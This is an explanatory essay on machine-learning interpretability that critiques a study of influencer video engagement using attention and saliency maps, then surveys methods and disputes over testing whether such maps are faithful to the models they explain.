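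They tried to predict five outcomes for each video: views, comments per view (their measure of engagement), likes per view, likes per dislike, and the sentiment of the comments. For sentiment, Google's language software scored up to 25 of each video's top comments from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). They averaged each video's scores and split the videos at the median, 0.34, into "positive" and "not positive", so a video averaging 0.3 counted as "not positive" even though its comments were mildly positive on average.

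Rajaram and Manchanda used a separate network for each input and each outcome. BERT processed the title, the first 160 characters of the description, and the transcript of the first 30 seconds. YAMNet, which recognises 521 kinds of sound, processed the soundtrack, and extra layers processed its output moment by moment. EfficientNet-B7, a large image network, processed the thumbnail (the still picture that advertises the video) and five frames from the first 30 seconds. All three had already been trained on much larger datasets, which matters because only 972 of the videos were used for training. Rajaram and Manchanda used another 324 to decide when to stop training and held out the remaining 324 for testing. A final model combined the networks' predictions with other information, such as the channel, the upload date and the video's length.

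| Input | Typical miss on views | Accuracy on sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Title | factor of 5.3 | 72% |
| Description | factor of 4.8 | 69% |
| Transcript | factor of 5.8 | 70% |
| Soundtrack | factor of 7.2 | 65% |
| Thumbnail | factor of 22 | 68% |
| Five frames | factor of 9.3 | 68% |
| Everything combined | factor of 3.0 | 75% |
| (Guessing, without any input) | factor of 10 | 50% |

The networks predicted the natural logarithm of the views, so the title network's error of 1.66 means that a typical prediction is too high or too low by a factor of about 5.3. Rajaram and Manchanda wrongly convert it into "± 5.26 views". For the median video, which has about 140,000 views, a typical prediction could be anywhere from 27,000 to 740,000. That is still better than guessing the average for every video, which is off by a factor of 10. The frames network was barely better than guessing the average,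 and the thumbnail network was much worse.

The sentiment results are respectable but don't clearly distinguish one input from another. With 324 test videos, chance alone typically shifts an accuracy near 70% by two or three points. BERT scored the same as a much simpler network on descriptions and transcripts, and two points higher on titles.

### The parts that were readable already

Rajaram and Manchanda tried seven ways to combine the predictions and the ordinary facts. The best was ridge regression, a weighted sum whose training penalises large weights. On sentiment, it tied with a deep neural network. On views, it was off by a factor of 3.0, compared with 3.1 for the deep network, 3.4 for random forests and 4.2 for boosted decision trees. So at this last step, a readable model did at least as well as the opaque ones. This is the study's best evidence against a trade-off, but it doesn't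 involve post-hoc interpretation.

A weighted sum also allows each part of a video to be scored separately. In one example, the transcript's predicted engagement was at 7% of the possible range and the frames' was at 65%, so the influencer would know to revise the transcript first.

But each network in the study took only one modality as input, so ridge regression's better performance is only weak evidence about whether interactions between modalities matter. Rajaram and Manchanda continued revising the study under the title *Unboxing Engagement in YouTube Influencer Videos* (2020), and the November 2023 version adds a network trained on all the inputs jointly. It did worse than the weighted sum, scoring 69% on sentiment against 74%. However, training it on the raw videos would have taken years on their equipment, so they used other networks to condense the inputs first. They attribute its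 worse performance to the information this lost, which is plausible.

Rajaram and Manchanda fitted the regression's weights using the networks' predictions for the same videos the networks were trained on. A network that had memorised those videos would predict them better than it predicts new ones, so it could get too much weight. This affects any claim about which input matters most, but not the accuracy on held-out videos.

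The soundtrack's attention layer was also part of the model from the start. It is trained with the rest of the network, which would make different predictions without it. Rajaram and Manchanda compared the network with and without the layer. Adding it reduced the typical error in predicting views from a factor of 8.9 to 7.2 and raised accuracy on sentiment from 64% to 65%. So for audio, a part they later used for interpretation did not reduce accuracy. This experiment is stronger evidence than the general argument, but it covers only two outcomes and one design.

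### From single maps to general findings

Rajaram and Manchanda used regressions to summarise the maps of the held-out videos and kept only the associations that passed a two-step filter.

For text, the first regression tests whether the network gives more attention weight to tokens in brand names than to other tokens. The weights come from BERT's last layer, averaged over its parallel attention operations, and the regression controls for the influencer, the length of the text, the token's position and the ordinary facts about the video. The second regression tests whether videos with a brand name in the text have a higher or lower predicted outcome. An association passes if brand names get significantly more attention and their presence goes with a significant difference in the predicted outcome.

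Rajaram and Manchanda treated sounds the same way, with categories such as speech, music and animal noises in place of brand names. For pictures, they used a version of Grad-CAM that keeps negative values. They tested whether larger objects of some type, such as people or clothes, have a higher average gradient, and whether the objects' size is associated with the predicted outcome in the same direction.

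The second regressions produced 115 coefficients of interest, 29 of them significant at the 5% level. Sixteen of the 29 dropped out because the network's attention didn't increase correspondingly. One more, between animal sounds and sentiment, disappeared after controlling for the other modalities. This left 12 associations: eight for sound, two for text and two for pictures.

If none of the 115 associations were real, about six would still be significant by chance. Rajaram and Manchanda don't correct for this. The problem is worst for pictures, where 70 tests gave seven significant results and chance alone would give three or four. The attention step removes some of these flukes, but how many depends on how often elements draw extra attention anyway. For text, brand names drew significantly more attention in 11 of the 15 networks, and the step removed neither of the two significant results.

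The filter can't remove a confounder that the network has learned, although Rajaram and Manchanda describe it as a way to remove confounded relationships. If "iphone" mainly indicates a gadget review that attracts negative comments, a well-trained network will probably attend to the word and predict lower sentiment when it appears, so the association passes both steps. In the later version, they concede that a spurious relationship may get through "by coincidence", but this one would get through because training rewards the network for finding such patterns.

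The size of the attention effect is also a poor guide to the size of the association. In the network that predicted engagement from the transcript, brand names received 626% more attention than other words, yet their presence had no significant association with predicted engagement. In the corresponding sentiment network, they received only 37% more attention, but the association was very strong. Some brands may raise engagement and others lower it, which would explain the null result, but the attention weights still didn't show which network had the stronger association.

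Both surviving picture results concern engagement and come from the network that saw only the five frames. Larger images of people, and of clothes and accessories, were associated with more predicted comments per view. In the final regression for engagement, the frames network's prediction received 0.27% of the total weight, compared with 43% for the title network's prediction. A heat map of the frames may therefore be faithful to the frames network and still explain almost nothing about the study's best prediction.

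### Brand names in the first 30 seconds

The result in Rajaram and Manchanda's abstract is about brand names that come early in a video. About 17% of the videos have one in the first 30 seconds of the transcript, which would be around 56 of the 324 held-out videos. The sentiment network gave brand tokens 37% more attention weight than other tokens, so if an ordinary token gets 1%, a brand token gets about 1.37%.

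Videos with an early brand name also had 81% lower odds of a "positive" prediction. If a video without the brand had a 50% probability of a positive prediction, the same video with the brand would have a probability of about 16%. With controls for sounds and pictures, the odds were 89% lower, which would make the probability 10%.

These figures describe a network's predictions, not the comments themselves. The network classified 70% of the held-out videos correctly, so it must have learned a real pattern, but it may exaggerate the role of brands or apply a rule too broadly. The regression also uses few videos. When Rajaram and Manchanda separated brands in the first half of the text from brands in the second half, the odds were 51% and 75% lower, and neither result was significant. Both results are in the same direction as the main one, so they don't contradict it, but dividing the cases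 leaves little evidence.

They then gave each brand its own coefficient. About 70% of the brands that combined high attention with low predicted sentiment were in consumer electronics or video games. They suggest that brands in these categories ask influencers to leave the brand name out of the first 30 seconds, test the effect, and perhaps place it elsewhere. But the US Federal Trade Commission recommends that influencers disclose sponsorship near the beginning of a video, and fewer than 1% of the videos used words such as "ad" or "sponsored" in the first 30 seconds. Following the suggestion could easily make early disclosure even rarer.

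The word "attention" caused confusion as the result spread. *Social Influencers Can Boost Attention Paid to Brands Yet Erode Sentiment* is an interview with the researchers, Rajaram and Manchanda, on the website of the University of Michigan's business school. Neither the headline nor the interview makes clear that "attention" refers to BERT's attention. A marketing manager would naturally think it means that viewers notice the brand more, which the study never measured. Rajaram and Manchanda also say in the interview that brand mentions "hurt" some brands more than others, although they write in the paper that field experiments are needed before anyone draws causal conclusions.

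The later version makes it easier to confuse the network's attention with the viewer's. Its framework comes from eye-tracking research on print advertisements, in which an element of the ad attracts the viewer's gaze, and the gaze affects how well the ad works. Rajaram and Manchanda replace the viewer's gaze with the network's attention. They cite a correlation between the two, but a network could predict angry comments from a word that viewers hardly notice.

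### The argument for no trade-off

The reasoning behind the claim has three premises:

1. Networks that form their own features predict better than models with hand-made features.
2. Interpreting a network after training leaves its predictions unchanged.
3. The interpretation reveals what the network relies on.

If all three premises are true, a researcher can have the better predictions and understand them too. The premise that the predictions don't change is true by construction, but it would also be true if the map were filled with random numbers, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the other two premises.

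Rajaram and Manchanda cite earlier marketing studies, on subjects such as product returns and brand images, to support the advantage of learned features. On their own videos, they compared BERT with four other text networks, the audio network with two reduced versions of itself, and EfficientNet-B7 with a small image network. These comparisons show that they chose good networks, but not how interpretability affects accuracy, because none of the alternatives is a readable model with hand-made features.

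In one partial exception, Rajaram and Manchanda estimated how much brands matter by fitting a ridge regression with only two features, which recorded whether a brand name appears in the first half of the transcript and whether one appears in the second half. The regression predicted sentiment with 58% accuracy, compared with 70% for BERT and 50% for guessing. They conclude that brand mentions explain 39.7% of the variation in sentiment, but the figure is the share of BERT's improvement over guessing that the two features achieved. The result also casts some doubt on the claim that hand-made features predict poorly, because a model with twenty of them might get much closer to BERT's accuracy.

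Rajaram and Manchanda had already measured the other features for their filter: the duration of speech, music and animal sounds, and the size of people, clothes and packaged goods in the frames. They put all of these into a single regression along with the brand mentions. They ran it to explain the networks' predictions, so they never reported how well the same features predict the actual sentiment of held-out videos. Doing that would have measured the trade-off directly, with almost no extra work.

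An even simpler baseline would be the channel's own average. The random split left around 30 videos per channel in the training set, and channels differ enormously in their audiences. In the final regression for views, 57% of the total weight was on the ordinary facts, including 21% on the identity of the influencer. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of a model with only those facts, so the networks' contribution beyond them is unknown. If it were small, the claim would be true on these data only because there was hardly any trade-off to avoid.

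The December 2020 paper doesn't test the remaining premise, that the interpretation reveals what the network relies on. A simple test would be to delete "iphone" from the transcript, run BERT again, and see whether the predicted sentiment improves. Roughly 56 transcripts mention a brand, so this would take minutes. In the later version, Rajaram and Manchanda write that earlier machine-learning research has validated their types of network for explaining predictions. But researchers who study attention weights disagree about whether they can serve as explanations.

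They did get good evidence about whole modalities, by changing the input and observing the output. In the jointly trained network of the 2023 version, they shuffled the transcripts among the videos, so that each video got someone else's words, and left everything else in place. Accuracy on sentiment fell from 69% to 52%. When they shuffled the soundtracks or the frames instead, it stayed at 69%. So the network's accuracy on sentiment depended heavily on the transcripts and apparently not at all on sound or pictures. But they did not go on to interpret this network, and the test doesn't show which words, moments or pixels mattered.

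The interpretation also uses hand-made features. Rajaram and Manchanda kept such features out of the networks' training, but they can only find associations for elements they chose to measure: names from a list of brands, eight categories of sound, and seven categories of object. If BERT had learned that viewers dislike a condescending tone, the maps might shade the relevant words, but no regression in the study would pick up the pattern. Moving the hand-made features from before training to after it protects accuracy but leaves much of the original problem with interpretability, because the networks can use anything in the video and the readable summary omits whatever the researchers didn't think to measure.

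### What the later versions changed

Two networks with the same design and training data can end up with different weights because training starts from random numbers. So for the November 2023 version, Rajaram and Manchanda trained each text and audio network 50 times and each image network 25 times. They kept an association only if it passed both steps of the filter in at least 80% of the runs.

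Accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of one to three percentage points on sentiment. The attention weights varied much more. The link between speech in the first 30 seconds and attention was significant in only 49% to 60% of the runs, depending on the outcome. The median effect was close to zero, and its direction probably varied between runs. In a single run in 2020, the networks for views and for likes per dislike had given speech significantly more attention. Each map may still be faithful to its own network, since two networks can reach the same accuracy in different ways. In that case, a map from one run describes that run rather than what influencer videos have in common.

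The repeated runs also show which of the 12 original associations hold up. The table shows nine of them, all for the first 30 seconds. The other three are missing because two involved views, which the new version no longer predicts, and one involved silence, which is no longer a separate category.

| Association in December 2020 | Runs with a link to attention | Runs with a link to the outcome | Kept in November 2023? |
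|---|---|---|---|
| Brand names, lower sentiment | 85% (average over brands) | 93% (average over brands) | Yes |
| Music, higher sentiment | 96% | 100% | Yes |
| Music, fewer comments per view | 92% | 100% | Yes |
| Music, fewer likes per view | 82% | 100% | Yes (now likes and dislikes per view) |
| Music, fewer likes per dislike | 82% | 78% | No |
| Speech, more likes per dislike | 56% | 78% | No |
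| Animal sounds, more likes per dislike | 52% | 90% | No |
| Larger people, more comments per view | 100% | 64% | No |
| Larger clothes and accessories, more comments per view | not given | not given | No |

Four of the nine results remain, and both picture results are gone. Other things changed too, so this isn't a clean replication. The new image network, VGG-16, is an older design than EfficientNet-B7 but did far better. Its typical error in predicting comments per view from the thumbnail was a factor of 2.6, down from 5.8. It also used 30 frames per clip instead of five. The regressions now cover all 1,620 videos, including those the networks trained on, whereas Rajaram and Manchanda had originally used only held-out videos to make the results more likely to generalise.

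Even when an effect kept the same direction, its size could change drastically. An extra half-second of music raised the odds of a positive prediction by 0.09% in 2020 and by 30.6% in 2023. At the 2023 rate, ten extra seconds of music would multiply the odds by about 200, which seems far too large an effect for any real audience. It more plausibly reflects how the audio network makes predictions, and that network classified sentiment correctly only 64% of the time.

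The result for brand names held up, but the advice based on it was less well supported. More attention went with lower predicted sentiment for 42.5% of brands and with higher predicted sentiment for 21.6%. The same pattern now passed the filter for brand names in the middle 30 seconds of the video, and it missed the threshold by one percentage point for the last 30 seconds. So there is little reason to expect that moving the brand name later in the video would help.

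Rajaram and Manchanda also added simulations using artificial data generated by a known rule. They report that their method recovers the rule, removes spurious relationships, and outperforms standard feature-selection methods. Because the rule is known, the simulations are a useful check on the filter, but they can't show that the attention weights of BERT, trained on real transcripts, reflect what BERT uses in those transcripts.

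The claim has become more modest. In January 2021, the summary of Rajaram and Manchanda's paper on the website of its publisher, the Marketing Science Institute, still presented the method as a way to avoid the trade-off. In the main text of November 2023, Rajaram and Manchanda still wrote that the interpretable networks "do not compromise on predictive ability", again because these networks did as well as or better than others. The November 2024 revision, the last before the current one of May 2025, no longer has the sentence about the trade-off in its abstract.

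In its place, Rajaram and Manchanda describe deep networks as black boxes that are especially hard to interpret when people have no ground truth to check against. They now offer the two-step filter as a way to choose which relationships to test for causality. This use is easier to defend, because a shortlist can save researchers some field experiments even if a few of the maps behind it are wrong.

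## How can a map be tested against the model it explains?

Deleting "iphone" from a transcript and running the network again would check a single score in a single map. Researchers check a whole map by extending this idea to its full ranking of units. They have no known right answer to compare the map with, since anyone who already knew what the network relies on wouldn't need the map. Every test therefore uses a substitute for the right answer, and critics have found a fault in nearly every substitute.

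### Removing and restoring units

A deletion test removes an input's units one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and runs the network after each removal. Suppose an input has three units and the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9. Removing the units in the map's order lowers the probability to 0.5, 0.3 and then 0.2. These are drops of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 from the starting value, with a mean of 0.57. In a random order the probability might fall to 0.8, 0.7 and then 0.2, a mean drop of 0.33. Both orders end at 0.2 because every unit is gone by then, but the map's order removes the important ones sooner. The random order is a necessary baseline because a fragile network's probability falls quickly whichever units are removed.

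An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the units in order of score, highest first, so a good map makes the probability rise early. *RISE* (2018) popularized the deletion and insertion tests. Most papers now report the area under the probability curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

Some maps pass these tests by a clear margin. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) compares the order given by SHAP scores with random orders on 30 sales series. The SHAP order did better by an average of 0.22 on deletion and 0.27 on insertion, and both differences were statistically significant with every random seed tested.

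Other maps pass the insertion test but fail the deletion test. *AgroVisNet* (2026) describes a network that recognises diseases from pictures of leaves. Over 200 pictures, deleting pixels at random destroyed the prediction faster than deleting them in the order given by either of two Grad-CAM-style maps (the area under the curve was 0.225 for random deletion, against 0.356 and 0.340 for the maps), although the maps did better than random on insertion. The paper's explanation is that the leaf fills the frame, so plenty of diseased texture remains after a compact region is removed, and it treats insertion as the more informative test here. That may be right, but random deletion also scatters holes over the whole leaf, which could ruin the texture everywhere without targeting the evidence the network uses.

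Insertion is also biased. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), it tended to favour broad maps and ranked the methods in a different order from deletion, so the researchers did not use it as their only criterion.

Removal tests need to be adapted for video and text. *READ* (2026) ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, or all patches of all frames together, and replaces removed content with the clip's average. It includes a random order and a "centre" control that does not depend on the network. The centre control is sensible because people usually point the camera at whatever matters, so a map can look good just by favouring the middle.

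For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at a time and records how often the predicted class flips, instead of how far its probability falls. The paper also points out that the usual test, which measures the change in probability, is circular, because a method that scores each token by zeroing it and measuring that same change should, in theory, be unbeatable. Occlusion has the same advantage over gradients. A high deletion score for such a method partly shows that the method and the test share a definition of importance.

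### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with thousands of pixels replaced by grey is unlike anything in the network's training data. If the output collapses, the replaced pixels may have been important, or the network may just process unfamiliar images poorly.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour, a network's classification accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.5%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the necessary information, and most of the first network's drop in accuracy came from the unfamiliar input.

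Hooker and colleagues test maps with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The software makes a map for every training and test picture, replaces the top-ranked fraction of pixels in each with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with a random ranking and a simple edge detector.

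Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random on three large picture collections, at every fraction from 10% to 90%. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to 0 at each step on the way back, which gives crisper maps. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the input, did not help. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, both did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues had no explanation for this, but noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects.

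Retraining solves one problem but creates another, because ROAR then tests a different network from the one the map explains. Suppose a network predicts "phone video" from the word "phone" and ignores the picture, although the picture would do just as well. A faithful map attributes the prediction entirely to the word. When ROAR removes the word from every example and retrains, the new network learns to use the picture instead. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad ROAR score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant inputs can hide a drop in accuracy, and recommend looking for a sudden fall once the last copy of the information has been removed. This is a serious limitation for multimodal networks, because words and pictures often carry the same information.

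An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how easily we can confuse whether a feature carries information about the answer with whether a model uses it. They generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, with the 12 uninformative features on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as those 12 were removed, but with retraining it held until the informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues count this as a success for ROAR. But all 16 features share a common source of noise, and a least-squares model like theirs uses the uninformative features to cancel it. The original model therefore did depend on them, as the test without retraining showed. ROAR was better than that test at identifying the informative features, but worse at showing which features the original model used.

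*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a cue. If a map neatly covers every bird, the damaged pictures contain bird-shaped holes, and a network can learn to recognise birds from those.

A map's ROAR score also depends on its shape. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of randomly removing part of a bird photograph without using the network. One removes scattered pixels and the other a single rectangle of the same total size.

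| Share of the picture removed | Accuracy after retraining, scattered pixels | Accuracy after retraining, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 66% |
| 30% | 73% | 44% |
| 50% | 71% | 28% |
| 70% | 68% | 17% |
| 90% | 62% | 5% |

The rectangle scores much better on ROAR, although it has nothing to do with the model. Song and colleagues then blurred ordinary maps without using the picture or the network, so the blurring couldn't add any information about what the network does. One kind of blur improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and another in 74. On ROAD, a later variant meant to reduce such side effects, the figures were 78 and 76. This bias may partly explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since removing whole objects also makes large connected holes.

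They also proved that a map can lose all its information about the model and still score better. For example, if images have two pixels and the label always equals the first, a faithful map highlights whichever pixel each model uses. Once that pixel is removed, a retrained network is right 50% of the time if it was the first pixel and 100% if it was the second, or 75% on average. If the map instead highlights the first pixel for every model, accuracy drops to 50%, which counts as a better score.

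### Scrambling the network

Some researchers test a map by changing the network rather than the input. If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back toward the input. After each step they recomputed the map and compared it with the original.

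As the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones, gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when no trained weights were left, and they looked very much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the test picture remained visible because the method multiplies by the input. A person looking at the map could easily have missed that the network was now random.

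Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Integrated gradients maps for these networks still showed a recognisable digit, and the researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate explanations. One could apply the same check to the influencer study by training a copy of the sentiment network on shuffled labels and seeing whether brand names still get extra attention. If they did, that attention would have little to do with sentiment.

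These results hurt guided backpropagation's reputation, perhaps more than they should have. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an image of a handwritten digit on a black background contains nothing else to highlight. A trained network's map should highlight the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike because of the task, regardless of the saliency method.

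Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, pictures contained both a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit and another the shape. In another, each picture paired two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both highlighted the right object, and both differed from the maps of a random network. Both methods pass by this standard, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the available methods.

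Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. The first is in how the test compares maps. It rewards a method whose map changes a lot, so a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise in this respect, so the test favours them.

The other problem is that replacing the top layers leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of top layers can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both before and after the replacement. Many networks also contain skip connections, which copy numbers past a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network, and the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a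 faithful map should also have changed little.

Binder and colleagues also ran a deletion test on 1,000 photographs, blurring patches instead of turning them grey. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers by fixed rules. They accept that damage to the network should affect the map, but advise using the randomisation test only for a yes-or-no answer, never for a ranking. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that some results depended on how the weights were randomised, which is another reason for caution.

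Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and starts the randomisation at the input end. This took away some of the advantage of noisy methods: the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.50 to 0.46 on one network and from 0.38 to 0.34 on another. The other version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel at all. It sorts the scores of each map into a histogram, and with $p_i$ for the share of scores in bin $i$, measures how disordered the map is:

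$$\xi=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The method's score is $(\hat\xi-\xi)/\xi$, where $\xi$ is the map's disorder for the trained network and $\hat\xi$ is its disorder for a fully random one. If the disorder rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the score is 0.2. The reasoning is that a random network produces more disordered outputs, so a faithful map should become more disordered too.

Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods. No method was best across all four combinations of network and data, and in some settings random numbers still ranked above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP. Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves by checking whether scores stayed stable under slight noise and changed under severe damage. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the new versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74 and the original between 0.52 and 0.69. One of the new versions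 scored highest in each of 16 comparisons, often by very little.

The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network was randomized, so all ten pass if the test is scored yes or no. Developers still use the test this way. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that its maps changed from a clear hand to a nearly uniform field after the upper part of the network was randomized. This shows that the maps don't only trace edges in the image, but a map can depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong finger.

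### Planting a cue

If researchers add a cue to the data themselves, they know something in advance about what a correct map should show. The audio tests did this with spliced singing and with coughs in "happy" clips. In the best-known case for pictures, the cue was there by accident. In 2019, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers took this as proof that the method had exposed a shortcut.

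Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, checked whether that inference is safe. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three versions. In the first, 80% of the dog pictures but only 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark over part of the image, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third had no watermarks. They trained networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the percentage of dog-and-cat pairs in which the network gave the dog the higher "dog" score.

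| Watermarks in training | Tested with mostly dogs marked | Tested with half of each marked | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 92% | 79% | 86% |
| On half of each | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 85% | 87% | 90% |

The networks trained with the watermark mostly on dogs lost 13 points when it stopped being informative, while those trained with an uninformative watermark lost nothing. The first group had therefore learned the shortcut, and a map that shows what a network has learned should highlight the watermark far more for that group.

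Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, and measured the average importance inside the watermarked area relative to the whole picture. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained over 45% of the variation in this measure, while whether the watermark had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3%. Even networks trained on pictures without watermarks produced maps that highlighted them, and the maps resembled the output of an edge detector. The maps of the horse pictures would probably have highlighted the watermark whether or not the network used it.

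A map that highlights an uninformative watermark isn't always unfaithful to the single prediction. The network may need to detect the watermark in order to subtract it from the dog's ear underneath, just as the least-squares model used uninformative features to cancel noise. A watermark can also disturb a network that has never seen one, and a map of that prediction should show the disturbance. But most people want a map to reveal shortcuts, and it can't do that if the watermark lights up almost as brightly for a network that doesn't rely on it as a shortcut as for one that does.

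Clark and colleagues also found that the watermark received much less importance when they encoded bright pixels as small numbers instead of large ones. This fits the earlier problem with black pixels in integrated gradients. The difference is hard to defend because the encoding of brightness is only a convention.

The result seems to contradict Yona and Greenfeld, whose maps ignored the irrelevant baboon. But they studied different methods and relied on example pictures instead of measurements over a whole test set. Planted cues are also a limited test in general, because researchers plant what is easy to plant. A watermark has sharp edges and a fixed appearance, and a method could do better or worse on a cue such as a condescending tone.

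### Is attention an explanation?

The dispute over attention weights began with recurrent networks, which read a text word by word and then use attention to combine what they have stored at each position. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such networks on a range of language tasks. They first compared the attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance and often found no correlation. Then they replaced a trained network's attention weights with very different ones, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. In many cases they could find weights that emphasized other words but barely changed the prediction.

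For example, suppose a review contains "awful" and "terrible", and both positions hold a value of −2. The weighted sum is −2 whether the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.1 and 0.9, but swapping them moves the shading from "awful" to "terrible".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the substitute weights had no connection to the rest of the network. Nobody had trained the network to produce them, and training might never lead to them. They proposed four checks:

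- Replace the learned weights with equal ones. If the network predicts just as well, it didn't need attention for this task, and the weights can't explain much.
- Train the same network several times from different random starts, to learn how much the weights vary anyway. An alternative set is only remarkable if it differs by more than that.
- Freeze the weights from a trained network and use them in a simpler diagnostic model. If they mark useful words, they should help it predict.
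- Train a whole new network to make the same predictions with attention as different as possible.

The last check produced networks with similar predictions and different attention. But their attention weights did poorly in the diagnostic model, so the ordinary weights apparently contained information about which words are useful that the artificial ones lacked. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude only that the earlier work had not disproved attention as an explanation. More generally, a developer can deliberately build a model whose maps don't show what it uses.

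The two papers are compatible, because learned weights can point to useful words on average without being the only weights that lead to a given prediction. Which finding matters more depends on what people want from an explanation. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that both sides wanted to know which input words were responsible for a prediction, and asks why anyone would use attention for that when other methods were designed for it. It's a good question, although those methods have since had problems too. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) expects the debate to continue for some time.

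The case for treating attention weights as an explanation is weaker for BERT than for these recurrent networks, because BERT's earlier layers have already combined information from different words. Rajaram and Manchanda trained their model repeatedly, which is in effect Wiegreffe and Pinter's check with different random starts.

### What no complete and linear map can tell

Testing may never settle some questions, because the scores don't contain the answers. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved this for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output's rise from the reference, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model.

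Consider a model with one input, a reference of 0 and an actual value of 1. Model $f$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model $g$ shoots up to 2 at the halfway point and comes back down to 1. Since there is only one input, completeness gives it all the credit:

$$a_f=f(1)-f(0)=1,\qquad a_g=g(1)-g(0)=1$$

The scores are identical, but a slight increase in the input raises the output of $f$ and lowers the output of $g$. A user who reads a positive score as "more of this would raise the prediction" would therefore be wrong about $g$, and couldn't tell from the score which model it came from. With several inputs, linearity allows the same construction for each one separately.

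The theorem makes this general. It assumes that the reference is far enough from the actual input to leave room for such detours, and that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way further off. Neural networks easily are. Suppose a user wants to decide between two descriptions, A and B, of how the model responds near the input, and applies any rule whatsoever to the scores. Then, for the least favourable models of each kind,

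$$P(\text{answer A}\mid\text{A is true})+P(\text{answer B}\mid\text{B is true})\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and always answering A achieves 1 + 0 = 1. So in the worst case, the scores are no more useful than tossing a coin.

The theorem shows that these methods can fail this badly in the worst case. It doesn't show that they do so on every trained network, and a network that happens to respond smoothly may cause no trouble. The scores still correctly divide up the difference from the reference. The mistake is using them to predict the effect of a change near the input.

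The theorem doesn't rule out simpler tools. It doesn't cover a plain gradient, because a plain gradient isn't complete, and the gradient does show the effect of very small changes. For larger changes, the user can make the change and run the model again, as many times as necessary. Each run tests only one narrow question, and the user has to know in advance what to ask.

### When the maps disagree

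Most people never run these tests. They try two or three methods and get conflicting maps. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had met this problem in their daily work. The paper also offers ways to measure it, such as the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. The result depends on the measure. If one method's top three words are "iphone", "broken" and "battery", and another's are "broken", "iphone" and "refund", their agreement is two-thirds when counting shared words but zero when counting matching positions.

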